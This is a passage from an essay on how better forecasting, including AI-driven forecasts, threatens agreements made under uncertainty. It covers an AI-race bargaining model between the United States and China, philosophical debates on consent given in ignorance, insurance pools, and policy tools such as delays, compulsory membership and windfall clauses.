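and when a curve bends downwards, spreading out $p$ lowers the average height. This is easy to see from even odds, where any news makes the contest more lopsided. It's less obvious when one side already leads. Say that the United States has an 80 per cent chance, and that next month's forecast will put it at either 70 or 90. If it goes to 70, the surplus rises from 8,409 to 9,353. If it goes to 90, it falls to 6,016. The average is 7,685, so good news for the trailing side doesn't make up for the bad.

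Forethought adds that the leader may prefer to wait for the forecast, even though both sides can gain by signing now. If the two sides always split the surplus equally, a deal today gives the leader 5,789 units and the trailing side 4,211. Waiting is worth as much to the leader as a sure 6,091, but only 3,759 to the trailing side. These two figures add up to 9,850, which is less than the 10,000 they could divide today. The trailing side can therefore keep 3,850 and offer the leader 6,150 to sign now, which is better for both than waiting.

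Better forecasting speeds all of this up. The more governments learn in a month about who is ahead, the more the odds spread out, and the more of the surplus is lost on average. The trailing side has the most reason to hurry, but it may find that hard to admit in public, since asking for an early deal could make it look weak.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The result depends heavily on the assumption that governments value resources logarithmically. People dislike risk less under the square root used in the insurance model than under the logarithm, and a government could also value resources in simple proportion to their amount.

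| How both sides value resources | Surplus at 50% | Surplus at 90% | Leader refuses an even split above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 9,800 | 6,016 | 92% |
| Square root | 4,900 | 1,763 | 70% |
| In proportion | None | None | 50% |

If both sides value resources in proportion to their amount, half of everything is worth exactly as much to them as an even chance of everything, so they gain nothing from making the deal instead of racing. Fearon's bargaining range exists even when neither side minds risk, because a deal avoids the costs of war. A deal on AI would have a similar advantage if the race could turn into a war or end in disaster for both sides, but Forethought's model leaves out that possibility.

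It's hard to say which row describes a real government. A government that mainly wants its citizens to be safe and prosperous could achieve that with a small share of a vast future, and would hate to gamble that share. A regime that wants its ideology to fill the galaxy might value each additional star as much as the last.

A likely winner will share equally only if losing would be bad enough, as with the countries that might pool their gains from AI. If the winner would take 9,000 units and leave the other side 1,000, a leader with logarithmic utility would refuse an even split when its chance of winning was above about 73 per cent, rather than 92 per cent.

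The two sides may also disagree on $p$. If each believes it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, each wants at least 3,981 units. That adds up to less than 8,000, so they can still split the resources evenly. With logarithmic utility, an even split remains acceptable until each side is more than about 92 per cent sure of victory, and with square-root utility until each is about 70 per cent sure. Beyond that point, an impartial forecast that returned them to even odds would let them agree. Overconfidence seems at least as likely as excessive modesty in such a race, so better forecasts could help at the start and do harm later. But as before the war of 1904, the best evidence about who is ahead is secret.

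Some deals depend on uncertainty about how much there will be rather than who will get it. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who doesn't mind risk, and Bob, who does. There is an even chance that they will both get 100 units or both get 10. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 if they get 100, and she agrees to pay him 8 if they get 10. Her expected amount rises from 55 to 66, while the sure amount that Bob would accept in place of his gamble rises from about 31.6 to 35.5. A rich country could insure a poorer one against disappointing returns from AI in the same way. A forecast of the world economy would end this deal even if it revealed nothing about how either country would rank.

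Finally, the model assumes that the winner keeps its promise, which is the assumption most favourable to a deal. Even an unreliable promise has some value if signing requires no concessions. When both sides are equally likely to win, an even split that the winner has only a 50 per cent chance of honouring is worth about 707 units to each side, compared with 100 for the race. But each side might have to slow its own programme or open it to inspectors, which would lower its chance of winning if its rival cheated. Forethought accepts that a power that became confident of taking almost everything would have a strong reason to defect and would not need to fear sanctions or a bad reputation afterwards.

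The climate models assume that every country can refuse to join and still benefit from the others' cuts. They yield a treaty of three out of ten countries that captures a small part of the possible gains. Forethought's model assumes enforcement, and at even odds it yields a deal that both sides would give almost anything to keep. Much of that gap comes from the models' different assumptions about promises, so the size of the surplus is a poor guide to the chance that two governments will secure it. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that the two countries had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about superintelligence, neither of which commits the winner of a race to share anything.

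## Whether consent given in ignorance has authority

If the ninety safe households vote down the flood pool, each of the other ten is 180,000 dollars worse off. Whether the ninety have wronged them is a separate question. A week earlier everyone was willing to share the losses, and perhaps that gave the pool some authority that it keeps even after people see the list of addresses. Or perhaps an agreement people make only because they don't know the facts shows very little about what they owe each other.

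One reason to give such consent authority is that it is impartial in effect. A household that can't tell whether it will pay or be paid has no way to favour itself, however selfish it is. The pool also improved everyone's prospects as they saw them at the time. And a household that pulls out after good news looks like a gambler who refuses to pay a lost bet. Katz (1990) observes in *The Assumption of Risk Argument* that someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses wouldn't think of complaining.

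### Consent people gave and consent they would have given

The comparison with a bet works only if the households had actually signed. Suppose they signed on Monday and the list came out on Tuesday. The safe households should then pay, because they bought cover against a risk they thought they faced and the ten relied on their promise. In the original story, though, the list appeared a week before the signing, so the safe households had not signed, although they would have.

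The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1973) gives an example in *The Original Position*. Suppose you own a painting and don't know what it is worth. On Monday you would have sold it for 100 dollars, but nobody asked. On Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. A court can't fairly make you sell it for 100 dollars on Wednesday just because you would have accepted that price on Monday.

Dworkin distinguishes a person's antecedent interest, which is the best bet given what he knows, from his actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. Before the list came out, the pool was in every household's antecedent interest, but it was in the actual interest of only ten. Someone with a ticket on a longshot might be wise to sell it before the race for twice what he paid, but that doesn't make it fair to take the ticket from him at that price when the horse is about to win.

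Dworkin accepted that if someone misjudges his own interest and signs a contract, his signature is still a strong reason to hold him to it. The painting example therefore undermines only hypothetical consent.

Hypothetical consent can matter when nobody can ask the person. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding should consider whether the man would agree to a transfusion, because the answer shows what he wants at the time of the decision. The ninety households, however, can be asked, and they have said no.

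What people would have agreed to can also point to a good argument. Dworkin imagines two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One proposes throwing the hand in. The other refuses because he knows he is going to win, although he would have accepted the proposal before the game. Dworkin thinks this suggests that the proposal is so fair that nobody without money at stake would object, but doesn't commit the player to it. Likewise, the ten households can cite their neighbours' earlier willingness as evidence that sharing the losses is fair, but that willingness doesn't create a debt they can claim.

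Many real agreements rest on a mixture of the two. A household that buys a year's insurance has really consented, but only for that year. Most citizens were born under their country's constitution and health scheme and never agreed to either. If the United States and China agreed today to share the gains from AI, their governments would have consented, but many of the people who had to hand over resources in 2050 would not have.

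Actual consent can also be defective. If one neighbour already had the list when he persuaded the others to sign, they could fairly say he had tricked them. Mongin (2017) argues that spurious unanimity, in which people agree only because their beliefs conflict, has no authority. The flood pool avoids both problems, since every household knew the same odds and nobody knew more.

### Deciding as if one knew

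In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) doubt that even genuine unanimity should be decisive. They imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind without treatment. A stranger, Teresa, can make only one of two medicines and must give it to both children. The equal medicine leaves both with considerably impaired vision. The risky medicine leaves one with excellent vision and the other with a severe impairment, and each child is equally likely to get the better result.

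| Medicine | Child | Utility if Adam is lucky | Utility if Bill is lucky | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Adam | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Equal | Bill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky | Adam | 1 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Risky | Bill | 0.65 | 1 | 0.825 |

A guardian who cared only about Adam would ask for the risky medicine, and so would one who cared only about Bill. The *ex ante* Pareto principle tells Teresa to do as they ask, because it requires her to choose whatever gives everyone the best prospects before the outcome is known. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think she should refuse, for these reasons:

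1. If Teresa knew which child would do badly, she should choose the equal medicine. The risky one produces slightly more utility in total (1.65 against 1.6), but it matters more to help the child who would be worse off.
2. She cares about what is really good for each child, so she should give more weight to a guardian who knows the outcome than to one who doesn't.
3. Guardians who knew the outcome would disagree with each other. Whichever child they told her would do badly, she would choose the equal medicine for that child's sake.
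4. If she knows that she would rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be, she should rank them that way now.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve call the last premise the Principle of Full Information. It is hard to reject, but it doesn't favour equality without the first premise. A utilitarian would choose the risky medicine whichever child was lucky, since 1.65 is more than 1.6, so under the principle he should choose it now. The principle also doesn't settle the choice when the facts could change the answer. With Adam as the only patient, for example, Teresa would want the risky medicine if she knew he'd be lucky and the safe one if she knew he wouldn't.

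This supports the flood pool, even though the pool also won unanimous support from people who didn't know the facts. Suppose that one of four members in the earlier insurance model will lose 64 of her 100. With the pool, each member gets a utility of about 9.17. Without it, three get 10 and the unlucky one gets 6. Teresa would choose the pool whichever member is unlucky. The forecast gives three members a selfish reason to leave, but an impartial person has no reason to change her mind.

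The argument can require more sharing than people would agree to in ignorance. Suppose running the pool costs 4 per member, so that each keeps 80 and has a utility of 8.94. Someone with a 25 per cent risk has an expected utility of 9.0 without the pool, so all four would vote against it. Teresa knows that one of them will have a utility of only 6 without the pool, and might choose the pool anyway.

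Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also hold that Teresa should find out which child a medicine would leave badly off if she can do so easily. She couldn't justify her choice to that child by saying that his guardian hadn't known either. As AI makes forecasts easier to get, officials may lose this excuse too. Yet members of an insurance pool can have good reason to keep their own risks unpublished. These views conflict less than they seem to, because an official who would choose the pool regardless of the forecast doesn't need to read it, unless reading it could help prevent some of the losses.

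### Fair chances and free choices

Defenders of the risky medicine can say that it gives each child an equal chance of the best result, so even if Bill ends up at 0.65, he had the same chance as Adam. Philosophers disagree about whether equal chances make the result fairer or matter only because they prevent favouritism. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave the question open. If fair chances matter, they would describe Bill's result as "0.65, after an even chance of excellent vision" and have Teresa compare that with both children at 0.8. Their principle would still apply, but it might then recommend the risky medicine.

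Overruling Adam and Bill would also seem high-handed if they were adults and both asked for the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that deferring to a badly informed choice may not promote a person's autonomy. They add that the medicine belongs to Teresa, so she takes no decision away from anyone. This second reply doesn't apply to the flood town, because the households there would be spending their own money.

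People may also have appointed the decision-maker to act for them. In 2009 an American task force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. It judged that the expected harms for each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits, although screening would have saved some women from an early death. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a woman's own agent shouldn't advise her to do something she can expect to be worse for her. But they think public officials must also care about how health is distributed, and might move resources from other services to make screening less burdensome.

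*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is not completely defined, because a person's prospects can depend on how we describe her. In the flood town, the owner of 12 Mill Lane has a one-in-ten chance of losing her house, while the owner of the lowest house is almost certain to lose it, and they may be the same woman. If a policy counts as improving everyone's prospects only when it does so under every description, the pool never qualified, because the owner of the highest house always stood to lose by it.

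### What to tell the people who lose

When someone loses a gamble, people often tell her that she could just as easily have won. In *Good reasons for losers*, Spiekermann (2022) thinks we owe losers reasons like this one, and that the reasons have to be true. He takes an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves all of them but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Another leaves 999 in every 1,000 children perfectly healthy but kills the remaining one through a random complication.

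Frick would choose the vaccine with the random complication because it gives every child a better prospect. He suggests it would make no difference if the children's genes had already determined which 1,000 would die, as long as nobody could find out in time. Spiekermann disagrees because a child who dies from a random complication could easily have lived, unlike a child with the fatal gene.

Frick compares a ticket for a truly random draw with a ticket for a draw whose winning number is already set. If the odds are the same and the second ticket comes with a little extra cash, he sees no reason to refuse it. Spiekermann answers that someone who buys a losing scratch card could have picked another card, whereas the child could not have picked other genes.

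This matters for forecasting because today's facts largely settle any loss that a model can predict from them. If the river model is right, the houses on high ground could not easily have flooded, so nobody can truthfully tell their owners that they might have been the ones who needed help. The more AI can predict, the less often this reason for helping will be available.

The ten households can offer a different argument for the pool. Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, test a rule by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it, and many of them look for the strongest complaint any one person could make. A safe household can complain that the pool makes it pay 20,000 dollars for nothing, but a listed household can complain that it is 180,000 dollars worse off without the pool. The listed household's complaint is nine times as large, and it doesn't depend on anyone's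 ignorance.

### Why Rawls's principles survive the news

Rawls might seem open to the painting objection, since nobody ever entered his original position. Dworkin also raises a dilemma. Ignorance in the original position stops people from rigging the rules, but it also makes them cautious, and some real people with valuable talents would do better under less cautious principles. If those less cautious principles are unfair, Rawls should be able to show it without the veil. If they are fair, it isn't clear why talented people should defer to a choice they would have made only in ignorance.

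Dworkin finds the answer in Rawls's account of why a purely hypothetical agreement should interest us. Rawls says its conditions are "ones that we do in fact accept", or that philosophical argument could persuade us to accept. Dworkin traces these conditions to a right to equal concern and respect in the design of political institutions. People have this right before they agree to anything, and the veil protects it by preventing them from favouring their own class, talents or ideals.

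On this account, a man who learns that he is healthy and gifted gains a motive to want different principles but no reason to think them more just. He can still argue that treating people as equals allows larger rewards for talent, but that argument would be equally good if someone with no talent made it.

Rawls required that people be able to keep the agreement once they know their position, and he called the difficulty of doing so the strains of commitment. Waldron (2015), in *The strains of commitment*, quotes Rawls's demand that people be able to honour an agreement "even should the worst possibilities prove to be the case". Average utilitarianism may fail this test because it can require some people to suffer great deprivation so that others gain more. In the earlier comparison of two economic systems, the people at the bottom of the system with the higher average might be unable to support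 it.

The most the pool can cost any household is 20,000 dollars, while the worst that can happen without it is a ruined house. This weakens any attempt by the ninety safe households to use this test themselves on the grounds that they now find the pool hard to support.

Rawls also has his parties assume that everyone will comply with the principles they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* connects this assumption with his view that moral principles must hold for everyone. Unwillingness alone therefore can't count as strain. If it did, the lucky could get better terms by saying that they would find any others unbearable, just as Matthew could get more evenings by threatening to play his trumpet.

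But if accurate forecasts left most lucky people truly unable to support a generous pool, Rawls's parties would have to take this into account, because they know general psychology. The survey experiments give little sign of such an inability, since most people's political views changed little after they got good news about their rank.

### Luck that nobody earned

Herzog argues that accurate prediction can also weaken a lucky person's claim to her luck. Nobody chooses her genes or her upbringing. As data reveal more about how these affect people's risks, it becomes harder for a healthy person to believe that she earned her low risk by behaving well.

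Suppose one woman has a 5 per cent risk of serious illness and another has a 45 per cent risk. Researchers find that genes and childhood account for 30 of the 40 points between them, and smoking for the other 10. Before the study, the healthier woman could credit her habits with the whole difference. Now she can credit them with at most a quarter of it. In the insurance model, where the loss is 64, the pool might charge the smoker an extra 6.40 and still share the 19.20 that neither woman controlled. After the study, the healthier woman no longer has a selfish reason to share, but she has a stronger moral one. Herzog leaves open which of these changes will influence people more.

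She also warns that data can make circumstances look like choices. An insurer with access to credit card records might charge a man more for eating badly when no shop in his neighbourhood sells healthy food. This is a serious limit on her argument, because a model can predict illness from shopping records without showing whether people eat badly because of taste, poverty or something else. Insurers may therefore be able to forecast risk accurately long before anyone knows how much of it people deserve.

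Sometimes the evidence will count against sharing. A family that paid less for its house because the house was near the river has already received something for taking the risk. The same will be true of everyone who buys a listed house after the list becomes public. Some philosophers also deny that desert matters here. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people can be entitled to what their talents bring them even if they did nothing to deserve those talents.

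Even a sound moral case for sharing may not persuade the people who most need to hear it. In the Swedish experiment, good news reduced support for redistribution mainly among people who believed that success comes from effort. Evidence about luck would have to change that belief before the moral case could persuade them.

### People who didn't know they had something to object to

The households that leave the flood pool have had good news, but in other cases people withdraw because they have learned that they will be hurt. Suppose 100 dockworkers vote on whether to let AI run the cranes in their port. Ninety will gain 5,000 dollars each, and ten will lose their jobs, which costs them 35,000 dollars each. If nobody knows who the ten are, each worker expects to gain 1,000 dollars, and all of them may vote in favour.

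A list of the ten would end this unanimity, but nothing of moral worth seems to be lost. The ten consented only because they couldn't know they would be the ones to lose. With the list, they can ask for compensation before the cranes arrive. The ninety could cover the ten's losses in full and still keep about 1,111 dollars each.

That doesn't mean the ten should have a veto. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) points out that if people can object to a policy because of how it turned out for them, it is hard to justify the risks that most public policies create. Spiekermann refuses to give losers a veto for a similar reason. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, takes a middle position that counts both the harm people suffer and the risks they live with.

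If consent given in ignorance were all that mattered, the ten would also have no claim to compensation after the vote. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* treats this as a defect of theories that judge a policy only by people's prospects beforehand, because such theories can't explain why society should compensate the victims of useful but risky practices.

Sometimes a forecast can remove the conflict. If doctors had a quick test for the fatal gene in Spiekermann's example, they could give the 1,000 children who carry the gene the vaccine that paralyses a leg, and give the other 999,000 the vaccine that leaves them healthy. The parents of the 1,000 would withdraw their consent to the second vaccine, and every child would live.

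## Ways to keep an agreement as forecasts improve

The flood town would still have its pool if the households had signed a week earlier, if the law had made them join, or if nobody had published the list. Governments and companies have tried versions of all three. Better forecasting weakens measures that rely on keeping people ignorant, but it can help with others, such as paying the losers.

### Signing before the forecast arrives

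Members can commit to a pool early by paying more of the price up front. In the insurance model, members who all face a 25 per cent risk pay 16 for a year's cover, and the low-risk half leave once a forecast shows that they could get cover elsewhere for 3.20. Suppose instead that members buy two years of cover and the forecast comes after the first. The pool could charge everyone 28.80 in the first year and 3.20 in the second. The total is still 32, but nobody leaves after the forecast because no competitor can offer even the low-risk half a better price.

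Some American life insurers do something similar. In 2003 the economists Igal Hendel and Alessandro Lizzeri found that customers were less likely to drop policies that charged more at the start. But members have to prepay for every year of cover after the forecast. Forty years of cover would require about 500 in advance, five times what each member owns in the model. If AI could predict people's lifelong health at birth, nobody would have time to prepay.

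Two governments can't prepay with wealth that AI hasn't created yet, so they need another way to hold the winner to its promise. Forethought suggests that rival powers could grow at the same pace, so that neither gets far enough ahead to break the deal safely, and each could retaliate against small violations. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and inspections to check each other's nuclear arsenals, and limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. Each government could also give AI systems the power to enforce the deal against itself, or the two could jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce it.

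All of these methods depend on each side knowing what the other is building. Forethought accepts that a government might develop the decisive technology in secret, but is still more hopeful than not. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objects that stronger parties have often broken such deals. Better forecasts would help each side catch the other cheating, but they would also help a government judge when it could cheat without fear.

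### The danger of signing too soon

People who sign early may not understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were living through very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little money, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought fears that people might sell their claims to future resources in the same way, when they could no longer earn the money back by working.

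It suggests allowing such deals only for people who can show that they understand them, and limiting stakes to perhaps 10 per cent of a person's future resources. A similar limit would still give two rival powers most of the benefit of an even split. In Forethought's model of the race, the winner controls 10,000 units and the loser 1. If the winner has to hand over only a tenth, the deal at even odds is worth as much to each side as a sure 3,000 units, compared with 5,000 from an even split and 100 from racing. The leader would prefer this deal to the race until its chance of winning reached about 98.5 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for an even split. Governments with logarithmic utility mostly want to avoid ending up with almost nothing, which a tenth is enough to prevent.

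Forethought would also let an arbiter void a deal that was clearly unwise given what the parties could have known. Courts already release people from contracts they signed under duress or by mistake, but not merely because they showed poor judgment. The parties could agree in advance to let a future AI model decide whether to void the deal. But whoever loses will want to call the deal a mistake, and better forecasting will make it easier to argue that the outcome was foreseeable.

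Governments more often protect themselves by signing for a limited time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) argues that states prefer short agreements with renegotiation when they don't know how the gains will be divided. Its main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which initially ran for 25 years. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* tested related predictions on a random sample of treaties and found that states limit the duration of agreements more often when they face more uncertainty.

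In Koremenos's model, renegotiation is less useful if chance events make it hard to tell how an agreement is working. AI that could separate a treaty's effects from chance would therefore make it more attractive to sign shorter treaties and renegotiate them. But a party that has grown stronger since signing will demand better terms, and Forethought warns that both sides might race for a strong position as the treaty nears its end. In the model of *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, countries also do best to cooperate less closely from the start if one of them may later pull out.

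The best time to sign would be late enough for people to understand the stakes but early enough that nobody knows who will win. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes an "intelligence explosion convention" timed for that moment, just before AI begins to speed up technological progress dramatically. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would announce that the moment had come. The United States would then pause its most advanced AI development for a month and host a meeting to draft treaties on issues such as new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

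MacAskill expects that the United States would probably still dictate the terms. He considers the objection that it could ignore them once it had enough power. He replies that it might keep to them anyway, or that the treaties could include guarantees, such as moving further development into an international project. The proposal also assumes that the leader is more than a month ahead, since otherwise it could lose its lead by pausing. Better forecasting would make the panel's job easier but leave it less time, because a model that predicts the explosion may also predict who will end up ahead.

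### Making people join, and banning the use of predictions

Compulsory membership is the most direct way to protect a risk pool as forecasts improve, because low-risk people can't leave and can only vote against it. Subsidies can partly replace compulsion. Congress cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero from 2019, and the markets set up by the Affordable Care Act survived, largely because the government paid part of most customers' premiums.

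Governments also forbid insurers to use certain predictions. A Florida Senate bill analysis explains that a 1996 federal law stopped American health insurers from making coverage decisions based solely on genetic information. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) then barred them from using it to assess customers or set premiums. But MTAS's *Not Included in GINA*, a guide from the University of Tennessee, notes that the act doesn't apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. It also doesn't protect people who already have symptoms or a diagnosis.

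Florida went further in 2020. Life, disability and long-term care insurers there may not ask for genetic test results or use them, according to the Florida Institute for Pediatric Rare Diseases' *Protecting Genetic Information in Insurance* (2026). But a life or long-term care insurer may consider a diagnosis in someone's medical record, even if a doctor made it from a genetic test (FindLaw, *Genetic information for insurance purposes*).

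Britain relies on a voluntary code that the government and the Association of British Insurers agreed in 2018. Insurers may ask for the result of only one predictive test, for Huntington's disease, and only when someone wants more than 500,000 pounds of life cover.

These rules distinguish a prediction of illness from an illness. AI will make that distinction harder to draw. If a model finds faint changes in a brain scan ten years before any symptoms, an insurer could call the result a diagnosis and a patient could call it a forecast.

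Insurers can also get around a ban by using other data. Suppose half the members of a pool carry a gene that gives them a 45 per cent risk, while the rest have a risk of 5 per cent. Without using genetic tests, an insurer predicts who has the gene from shopping and phone records, and is right 80 per cent of the time about both groups. The people it predicts don't have the gene then have an average risk of 13 per cent, low enough for them to leave the pool in the insurance model. Something like this may have happened after a court ruling stopped European insurers from pricing by sex at the end of 2012. The economist Stephen McDonald found signs that British car insurers then charged young drivers more if they worked in mostly male occupations.

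Insurers object that customers will buy more cover when they know something bad about their health that the company isn't allowed to use. In InsuranceNewsNet's *State genetic information bans not necessary, life insurance lobbyists say*, an industry representative says the foundation of individual life insurance is "us knowing what the applicant knows." There is some evidence for the insurers' objection. Emily Oster and colleagues found in 2010 that Americans with the Huntington's gene were up to five times as likely as other people to own long-term care insurance.

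This hardly affects the price of insurance, because only about one person in 10,000 has Huntington's disease. Personal health forecasts from AI would affect it more, because every customer could get one. If insurers couldn't use these forecasts and customers could leave, the low-risk customers would go and the price would rise for everyone else. A ban on using predictions is therefore safest where the law also makes people join. People could then read their own forecasts and see a doctor early without paying more for their insurance.

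### Rules that hide who will benefit

In 2001 the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule described "veil of ignorance rules", which leave lawmakers uncertain who will benefit from their decisions. Under the US Constitution, for example, Congress can't punish a named person by statute or make a past act a crime, so it has to write general rules about future conduct. A change in congressional pay can't take effect until after an election, so members who vote for a rise may not be there to receive it. Vermeule also argued that lawmakers who can't tell whom a rule will help may know less about whether it's a good rule, and have less reason to work on it.

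*Legislative sunrises* (Fagan and Levmore, 2017) discusses laws that take effect only after a long delay, such as an agreement to create new federal judgeships after the next presidential election. Congress tried something similar in 2024 with a bill for 66 judgeships, most of them in batches over about ten years. The Senate passed it without opposition in August, when either party might have won the presidency. The House didn't vote until December. By then everyone knew that Donald Trump would fill the first batch, so most House Democrats voted against the bill, and President Biden vetoed it. If both parties had trusted a confident election forecast in August, the deal might have failed sooner.

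A delay protects an agreement only if it is longer than the period people can forecast. The American government's flood insurance programme makes most new customers wait 30 days for cover, so people can't wait until a storm is on its way to buy it. If AI could predict floods two months ahead, the delay would have to be longer than two months.

We can use the earlier toy model of how people's positions change to estimate how long a law would need to be delayed. Suppose lawmakers want today's positions to account for less than a tenth of the differences between people by the time a law takes effect. The delay would have to be 57 years in the slowly changing world and about 7 in the fast-changing one. If AI could also foresee everything that will happen to people in the next ten years, the delays would have to be 67 and about 17 years, because each year of foresight adds a year to the delay.

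A long delay before a law takes effect gives people time to change it once they can see what it will do to them. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 included a tax on expensive health plans that would start in 2018. Congress postponed it twice and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it. Constitutional amendments are harder to repeal, and *Make Me Democratic, But Not Yet* (Herz-Roiphe and Grewal, 2015) argues that amendments with a long delay could make legislators behave more disinterestedly. The paper concedes that such amendments would worsen the familiar problem of constitutions letting a past majority overrule a present one.

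The people who choose a delay can also use it to favour themselves. *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (Gersen and Posner, 2007) points out that the timing of a law affects who benefits from it and who bears its burdens. Fagan and Levmore are wary of laws that bring benefits now and burdens later, as when a government borrows to pay for its spending.

Vague wording can hide who benefits from a treaty until someone has to settle a dispute. When governments created the World Trade Organization's appeals court, the Appellate Body, in 1995, they left unclear when a country could use special protective tariffs. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) describes how the United States learned from a series of rulings that the court was unfavourable to it, and disabled the court in 2019.

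Bowen and colleagues model agreements that either side can leave at any time. Suppose two countries each get 1 a year without a treaty. Under the treaty, one of them will win a ruling worth 8 about once a year and the other will never win, but nobody knows which country is the winner. Each country stays as long as it thinks it has at least a one-in-eight chance of being the winner. The first ruling reveals the winner and the other country leaves, so the treaty lasts a year on average. If rulings come half as often, the treaty lasts two years on average, but each country then needs at least a one-in-four chance to stay. Bowen and colleagues conclude that slow rulings can be better overall if other people benefit while the treaty lasts, for instance from lower tariffs. If an AI system could predict the first ruling, the country that would never win would leave without waiting for it.

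The evidence that veils lead to good rules is weak. In *Veilonomics*, Voigt (2015) surveyed theory, experiments and real constitutions on questions such as whether thicker veils lead to more redistribution, and concluded that the evidence refutes the main claims about veils.

### Paying the losers

A distributional forecast can help a government compensate people who lose from a change in the law. Masur and Nash (2010) explain that when governments help these people, they usually either exempt what they already do or pay them for having to stop. An accurate forecast helps a government identify them and pay them the right amount. Similarly, the members of the climate treaty could pay a reluctant country what it would get by leaving.

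The losers also have to believe that they will be paid. In the port example, AI-run cranes would bring ninety dockworkers 5,000 dollars each and cost the other ten 35,000 dollars each. If the ten think the ninety are only 50 per cent likely to keep a promise of compensation, they will want to be promised 70,000 dollars each. That comes to 700,000 dollars, but the ninety gain only 450,000. Those gains can cover a large enough promise only if the ten think payment is at least 78 per cent likely.

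The ten have good reason to doubt it, because once the cranes are running they have nothing left to withhold, and the ninety could outvote them. In 1962 Congress promised help to American workers who lost their jobs because of lower tariffs. The government approved no petitions from workers until 1969, and union leaders came to call the programme "burial insurance". Congress let the programme lapse for new applicants in 2022.

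The obvious remedy is to pay the ten before the cranes arrive, which is possible if a forecast identifies them in time. Paying first is harder when the money will come from a technology that doesn't exist yet. Forethought notes that in most common law countries people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. If a government auctioned off resources in space, people could put some of their present wealth in escrow, with a third party holding it until the outcome was known. If the government gave everyone a share instead, a deal to redistribute those shares might have no legal force until it was too late to make one. Giving the likely losers shares in AI companies now would partly avoid this problem, because they wouldn't have to rely on a later payment.

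An agreement can also specify different terms for different outcomes. In Fagan (2016), in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, climatologists want a carbon tax and sceptics oppose it. Lawmakers could pass a tax that applies only if average temperatures rise 1.2 degrees above pre-industrial levels. A sceptic who would accept the tax if warming were real can vote for this, and no forecast should change her mind. But some sceptics might vote for it only because they expect never to pay. Their support would be spurious, and a convincing forecast of warming would end it. (The world has since passed 1.2 degrees.)

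### Keeping the forecast from people

A government could instead try to suppress the forecast. Because of the Hirshleifer effect, the members of an insurance pool might vote for this before anyone knew who was at high risk.

France has restricted some kinds of forecasting by law. A 2019 law makes it a crime to use published court decisions to analyse or predict how individual judges behave, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. In 1977 France also banned the publication of opinion polls in the week before an election, but foreign websites later made the ban hard to enforce, and in 2002 France reduced it to the last day of the campaign and election day itself.

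AI forecasts would be even harder to contain, because people can make new ones. To keep the list of ten houses secret, the town would have to stop anyone with a good model and a map from producing it again. A ban would mostly stop ordinary households, while a large insurer or a foreign government could run its own model in private. The town would then have a few informed people and many uninformed ones, which is the situation in which low-risk members leave a pool and voters reject a reform that would benefit most of them.

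Secrecy also deprives people of warnings, such as the one that would let the ten families move out in time. The town would do better to withhold the list until every household had signed, then publish it immediately. This works only if someone can control when the forecast is released and nobody with early access uses it to avoid signing.

### Citizens, states and firms

A national government has the most options. It can make everyone join a health scheme, let people see their own forecasts and forbid insurers to use them. It can also tax the winners from a reform and pay the losers before the reform starts. Together, these measures let people benefit from a forecast's warnings without breaking up the insurance pool. The main danger is that a majority will vote to repeal the scheme, so a government might put the most important protections in a constitution before people know who will lose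 from them.

States can't force one another to join a treaty, and they can't stop rivals from making their own forecasts. Their most promising agreements are early ones with modest stakes and payments that depend on who wins the AI race. A treaty that halted the race would also keep both sides uncertain about who would have won. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose such a treaty, with legal bans on dangerous research and several ways to check compliance. They think it would work technically if governments adopted it today, but that progress in AI could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

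Competing AI firms can make promises before they know which of them will succeed. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", in which AI companies would commit to giving away part of any extremely large profits. OpenAI had done something similar in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and left anything above that to its non-profit parent. In 2025, when very large profits looked much more likely, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company, after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

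In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The suggested trigger was a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. The promise therefore depends on OpenAI's own forecast, made when it would have the most to lose by admitting it was behind. A government could write the same terms into law for every company in its territory and appoint an independent forecaster. Companies abroad could still race unless their own governments agreed to do the same.
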